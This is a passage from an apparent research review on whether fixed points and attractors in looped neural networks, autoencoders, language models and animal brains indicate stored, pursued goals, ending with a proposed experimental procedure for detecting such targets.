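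Two models learned to predict the next token using five loops. One was trained by sending errors back through all five, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25% when it ran for 64 loops. The rise was only 2% for the other model, which was trained by sending errors back through just the last two loops. This result matters most for finding goals because it means that whether a looped model has usable fixed points can depend on a detail of the training procedure, even when the task is the same.

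A fixed point also doesn't show that the network has moved towards anything over successive steps. *Solve the Loop* (2026) presents models trained explicitly to reach a fixed point. Their initial guess became good enough that, without looping, they matched or beat Parcae models of the same size that looped eight times.

### When the fixed point is the answer to a puzzle

In puzzle-solving networks, a fixed point can represent an outcome. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained looped networks so that their stable states would be solutions to Sudoku puzzles and mazes. The looped networks solved 99.8% of a set of very hard Sudokus, while a 64-layer network without loops solved 2.6%. They ran for at most 16 iterations during training, but kept improving when they ran for over 1,000.

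These networks also have spurious attractors, stable states that represent wrong answers. More iterations can't correct a network that has entered the wrong basin, so Huang, Geng and Kolter restart it from many random states and favour the runs that converge best.

The network is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, since it moves from a wide range of starting states to one correct grid. But the puzzle stays in the input throughout and nothing the network does can change it, so its target lasts as long as it works on that puzzle.

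Good answers don't require fixed points, either. Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, show one of these networks working on a maze while its state cycles and its answer alternates between right and wrong. They average the output scores over the trajectory instead of using the last state. If the score for the correct choice alternates between +3 and −1, and the alternative's score stays at 0, the correct choice's average of +1 gives a steady correct answer. In some settings, networks trained this way settled less often than the originals but were still highly accurate.

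*Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) describes a looped network that has a fixed point whatever its weights are. Its state is a probability distribution, and by Brouwer's theorem any continuous map from the set of such distributions to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Training determines only which fixed point the network reaches. The same theorem covers tanh networks with a constant input, so the existence of a fixed point is not evidence of goal-directed computation in either kind of network.

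### Attractors in autoencoders

An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an input into a short code and a decoder network that reconstructs the input from that code. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) turn the autoencoder into a repeated map by decoding a code, encoding the result, and repeating. If the combined map sent a code z to tanh(2z), the autoencoder would have the same two attractors as the one-unit memory.

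The attractors give some information about what the network has learned. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019) showed that autoencoders with far more capacity than their data requires can store training examples as attractors. Fumero and colleagues later trained 30 autoencoders on small images, with codes of between 2 and 512 numbers. With codes of up to 16 numbers, the attractors closely resembled training images. With longer codes, the resemblance was weaker and the networks reconstructed new images better.

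They also started the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from 4,096 random codes. The attractors it reached decoded to textures and geometric patterns. Combining a few attractors reproduced images from six collections, including satellite and medical images, more accurately than combining the same number of random codes.

Under certain assumptions, each step of the cycle moves a code towards regions where the training data are denser, so an attractor is something like a typical example. The network settles into an attractor only when an analyst repeats the cycle, because in normal use an autoencoder encodes once and decodes once.

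The same reservation applies to Fumero and colleagues' preliminary test on language models. They fed the last layer's output back into the first layer 300 times for each of 1,000 pieces of text, using Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2-1.7B, whereas in normal use a model picks a token from that output and starts again from the token. The activations stayed bounded and changed less as the passes went on, which suggests that attractors may exist, but the researchers didn't identify any.

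### Rewriting the same text

Feeding a model's text back to it is a more natural way to apply the model repeatedly. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models from 2024 to paraphrase English sentences, then to paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar versions.

To measure this, they compared each text with the one from two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. In a related test, a text and its direct paraphrase scored only 0.32. A text that had stopped changing or was drifting slowly would also score highly, so their comparison of all pairs of rounds is better evidence. It found that texts from odd rounds resembled each other, as did texts from even rounds.

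The instruction to paraphrase probably explains why the cycle has two steps. Each paraphrase has to differ from the current text, which rules out a fixed point, and the previous version is an easy text to return to. Wang and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4o-mini or similar models the previous version, so that each new text had to differ from two others, and the cycle then had three steps. In each round they picked the most probable of ten candidates, which encourages repetition. The cycle weakened when they picked one at random.

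The cycle withstands some disturbance. Changing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms and to 0.62 with word swaps. But the score can't show whether the text returned to the same pair of versions or moved to a new pair.

Here the model's output becomes its next input, so the loop is closed, and it has an attractor. The attractor is still a poor candidate for a goal, because each sentence ends in its own pair of versions, and a thousand different sentences lead to roughly a thousand different pairs. It would be a much more interesting candidate if they had all led to the same text or the same opinion.

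### Does a fixed point hold a target across tokens?

In a looped language model, a fixed point is a state that more loops would not change for the current text, so the computation on the current token has finished. The model then outputs a token, which changes the text and therefore the fixed point.

None of these studies links a fixed point to a target that a model keeps over many tokens. Blayney and colleagues compared loops on unchanging texts, and Huang, Shi and colleagues measured resource use and accuracy. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, each target applies to a single puzzle.

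In the experiment with the smaller cache, later tokens could read only the settled keys and values of earlier ones, and the suitably trained models lost little accuracy. The settled states must therefore have contained most of what those models needed from earlier tokens. If one of the models kept a target while it worked through a maths problem, those states would probably contain it.

But the problem itself also remained in the text, so the model could have worked out what it was looking for again at every token, much as GPT-OSS-20B could when it received the whole grid before each move. A fixed point at one token would look the same whether the model did this or kept the goal from earlier tokens.

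## Which experiments can tell a pursued target from a resting state?

To tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or merely coming to rest, an experimenter has to disturb something and observe the response. Neuroscientists have done this in living brains with optogenetics, which uses light to activate or silence genetically modified neurons. Their work provides the strongest causal evidence for attractors outside simulations.

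### Pushing activity in a mouse's brain

In one experiment, mice had to remember through a delay which way to move. During the delay, activity in part of the frontal cortex moved towards one of two end points, one for each direction. If the end points are attractors, activity that is briefly disturbed should either recover or go all the way to the other end point. When the researchers disturbed the activity with light, it usually recovered, but occasionally it switched to the other end point and the mouse then moved the wrong way.

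The switches connect the stored choice to the action, so they are good evidence that the brain stores a target and that the stored target drives behaviour, which are two of the three claims about goals. But the researchers disturbed the memory, not the movement, so we can't tell whether a mouse knocked off course would have corrected itself.

If a network has a line attractor, the effect of a push along the line should last, while the effect of a push to the side should fade. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control aggression. Male mice, with their heads held still under a microscope, watched another mouse attack an intruder. A dynamical model fitted to the recordings had a slow direction, the line, and a fast one. After removing the fighting mice,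 the researchers picked the five neurons that contributed most to one of these directions and stimulated them with two-second pulses, 20 seconds apart.

Activity rose with each pulse to the slow-direction neurons and had not returned to its starting level when the next pulse arrived, though it levelled off after the third. Pulses to the fast-direction neurons made activity jump briefly, then return to roughly where it had been. In the most informative version, Vinograd and colleagues first moved the activity along the line and then pushed it sideways. It returned to its new position on the line instead of the original one. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons outside both groups did not move the activity in either direction.

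The activity also drifted slowly back down the line, with time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds, so this is a slow manifold rather than an exact line attractor. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar return after pushes off the line in freely moving female mice.

None of this shows that the mice were pursuing a target. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* interprets position along the line as the intensity of an aggressive motive, which lasts through the pauses between attacks. That intensity can make an attack more likely without specifying an outcome to reach. Vinograd and colleagues found a lasting state, but their experiment couldn't test for a target. Stimulation caused no obvious change in their mice's behaviour, but this is weak evidence either way because a mouse with its head held still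 can't attack.

### Three controllers in a corridor

A toy example helps show which tests are missing. Three controllers start at position 0 of a corridor and must stop at position 5, where there is a scent source.

- Controller A stores the number 5 and moves one step at a time towards the position it has stored. Its memory follows m(t+1) = m(t), so every value of m is a fixed point.
- Controller B stores the number of steps it has left, starting with 5. It moves right and counts down until it reaches 0, which is a stable fixed point.
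- Controller C has no memory. It compares the scent on either side and moves towards the stronger one.

| Experiment | A stops at | B stops at | C stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Push back by 2 midway | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Start at 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Move the scent source to 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Set the memory to 8 at the start | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Set the memory to 8 and push back by 2 midway | 8 | 6 | 5 |

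A fixed-point search would give a misleading ranking. B has a stable fixed point that attracts every starting value, but it misses position 5 whenever something moves it. C always reaches the scent, even though it has no hidden state and therefore no hidden fixed point. So a hidden fixed point is neither sufficient nor necessary for reaching a target reliably.

Pushing the hidden state can mislead too. Suppose all three have arrived at 5, and we raise A's memory from 5 to 6 and B's counter from 0 to 1. A's memory stays at 6, and A walks to 6. B's counter returns to 0, but B takes one more step in the process and also ends at 6. An analyst who checked only whether the hidden state recovered would conclude that B is robust and A isn't.

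Changing the memory excludes C, which does not respond to the change, but A and B both go to 8. Pushing the controller midway excludes B, but A and C both return to 5. Doing both in the same run produces a different result for each controller. It also excludes a version of B that calculates the number of steps from its starting position, then takes them without checking where it is. That controller would pass the test of starting at 2, but it would stop short after a push.

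### Flies that hold a heading

The closest known animal counterpart to controller A is a fruit fly walking in a straight line. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tethered flies on a floating ball and showed them a bright bar that moved around them as they turned, as the sun would. Flies in this set-up often hold one arbitrary heading for hundreds of body lengths. Two groups of neurons, EPG and FC2, each represent an angle by the position of a patch of activity. While the fly walks straight, the two angles generally agree, so either group might represent the fly's current heading or the heading it is trying to keep.

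To separate these possibilities, the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, as if something had turned the fly. The EPG activity shifted by about 90 degrees, but the FC2 activity stayed where it was on average, and the fly turned back to its old heading. The comparison included only trials on which the fly clearly turned back, so it shows what the goal signal does during a correction but not how often flies correct themselves.

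The experimenters then changed the goal directly, using light to move FC2 activity between two places that should correspond to headings about 180 degrees apart. The flies' headings differed by 166 degrees on average. Control flies, whose FC2 neurons did not respond to the light, did not switch headings in this way. The same place in the brain corresponded to different headings in different flies, so a map from states to targets has to be made separately for each fly.

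A third group of neurons, PFL3, compares the two angles. In the model that Mussells Pires and colleagues fitted, the activity of each cell is

f( cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref) )

where H is the current heading, G is the goal, H_pref and G_pref are the angles the cell prefers, d is the relative strength of the goal input and f is a nonlinear curve. Some of these cells promote left turns and others right turns. The difference between their total activities is zero when the heading matches the goal, and otherwise turns the fly towards it. This is the neural version of A's rule of stepping towards the stored position. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, also traced the path from the fly's compass to its walking, through PFL3 and a related group of cells.

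The evidence for pursuit is therefore much better than in the mice, but the evidence for an attractor is weaker. The light held the FC2 activity in place during each test, so we can't tell whether the neurons would have kept it there on their own. The flies do remember a heading somehow. In another task, wind blew from one direction for 30 seconds and then stopped, and the bar jumped by 180 degrees. The flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from.

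### Following a scent or remembering where it was

Insects tracking a smell look like controller C, but *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation* points out that memory could help them, because a smell carried by the wind comes and goes. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* by letting flies walk along a virtual corridor of vinegar odour. The flies followed one edge, repeatedly leaving the odour and coming back.

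For some flies, the corridor ran at 45 degrees to the wind. After ten minutes, the researchers removed the odour while the fly was outside the corridor. The flies kept walking in the direction that had previously led back to the odour, even when this took them hundreds of millimetres from where they had last smelled it. A fly that only reacted to its surroundings should have gone back to walking upwind, as flies usually do. This is better evidence of a stored target than finding the odour would have been, because nothing in the surroundings could have guided the flies that way.

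Other tests changed what the flies had stored. When the corridor bent to the opposite side of the wind, most flies lost it. A single training session that delivered odour whenever the fly walked in the newly useful direction improved tracking. When the researchers replayed an earlier sequence of odour pulses regardless of how the fly moved, the remembered direction soon faded. Silencing the FC2 neurons reduced the number of successful returns.

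The flies seem to have stored a direction rather than a position, because they did not search around the place where they had last met the odour. The FC2 activity pointed towards the odour only when the fly was outside it, starting several seconds before the fly turned back. Inside the odour, the activity followed the fly's current heading, so a recording made only there would not have shown the goal.

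Siliciano and colleagues suspect that the direction is stored in the strengths of connections between neurons, and that the FC2 activity only reads it out. If so, the best animal example of a pursued target may have no attractor that holds the target. A fixed-point search that treated the connections as constant would then not reveal how the fly remembers the direction.

### A procedure for a trained network

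An experimenter has far better access to an artificial network than to a brain, and can run these tests in order.

1. Find candidate states. Search for fixed points and slow points, and compare whole trajectories from trials with different targets. A consistent difference under the same current inputs shows that the network stores something related to the outcome. It could still be a route, a countdown or a record of the last cue.

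2. Check the states under real inputs. Let the network act normally, and see whether it visits these states and keeps them for as long as the target has to last. Then hide or move the outside cue while leaving the hidden state alone. If the agent still heads for the old target, it has stored something. If it follows the cue at once, it may be working like C.

3. Change the stored value. Replace the candidate part of the hidden state with the same part from a real trial that had a different target, and let the agent finish. If it reaches the new target, the stored value drives its actions. The measure has to be the destination, because almost any large push will change some action. *ManipScope* (2026), a study of robot control, likewise recommends checking whether an internal edit moves the robot's commands towards the new goal instead of counting every change as a success. Jensen and colleagues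 switched the route that a planning network represented, but this step would also require a record of where the agent then went.

4. Disturb the world while the new value is in place. Move the agent at several points along its way, and let it keep acting without a reset. If it still reaches the new target, it isn't replaying a fixed series of moves. In the mazes of Li and colleagues, this would show whether the transplanted hidden states held more than a fixed route.

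5. Block the usual route. Suppose a wall stands between positions 3 and 4, and a side passage starts at position 2. Controller A gets stuck at 3, because the passage would first take it away from its target. An agent that gets round the wall can use new means to reach the same end, which is the most demanding part of the third claim. An agent that fails may have a goal but lack the ability to find another way. Arghal and colleagues warn that poor ability can look like the absence of a goal. To check, we can leave the target in view. If the agent can then take the detour, but not when it has to rely on memory, it has probably stored a route instead of a place.

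6. Compare with control networks. Train one network to replay moves, as B does, and another with its target always in view, as C has, then run every test on them too. If the procedure also finds a stored, pursued target in these networks, it isn't measuring what we want. Random pushes of the same size are needed as well.

An agent that passes the third and fourth steps in the same run, while the controls fail, has a stored target that drives its behaviour and survives disturbance. This conclusion holds whether or not the first step found an attractor. If it did, we also learn how the network keeps its target stable.

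### A language model that keeps checking its instructions

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* shows why the second step matters. The researchers gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model, a list of short programming tasks to complete in order. Starting just before the next task, they made 250 attention heads read the task list from a different prompt. About 94% of the time, the model then wrote code for the next task on the other list, even when the two prompts used different programming languages.

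In the corridor example, this would be like moving the scent rather than changing the memory. The paper concludes that the model frequently recomputes its current sub-goal by comparing the instructions with the code written so far, and doesn't carry it forward from token to token. An internal signal for the sub-goal did last while the model wrote the code, so an analyst who saw only that signal could easily have mistaken it for a stored target.

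The same study tested whether the heads also track progress. The researchers replaced the signals the heads use to search the task list with signals from a prompt where more of the work was done. The model then skipped ahead to the predicted task about 57% of the time, compared with about 3% when they did this to the same number of random heads. The difference is fairly convincing evidence that the heads track progress, though much of the selection remains unexplained.

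Cutting 122 of the most important heads off from the instructions had little effect, while cutting off 250 sharply reduced the model's success. The smaller experiment alone would have wrongly suggested that these heads don't matter, because other heads can take over from them. A failed edit in the third step is therefore weak evidence that a network has no stored target. Models of this size also didn't reliably get past obstacles the researchers planted, so they would do poorly on the later steps.

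### Where the procedure becomes impractical

Testing every combination of ten stored values, ten starting positions and five moments for the push, with 20 repeats of each, takes 10,000 runs. That many runs is easy to do with a small network in a simulated maze. If each run is an hour of work by a software agent, the experiment takes more than a year of computing time, and the experimenter has to reset the agent's surroundings to exactly the same state before every run.

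Edits can also put a network into states it would never reach on its own, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Copying values from real trials reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the copied part may conflict with the rest of the hidden state. In a large model, the edit may also have to replace every layer's activations at once, as Arghal and colleagues found.

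The hardest requirement to meet is a list of possible targets. The researchers could work out that flies remember a direction because they thought to move and remove the odour. When an agent's goal is unknown, experimenters first have to guess which changes in the world are relevant to that goal.
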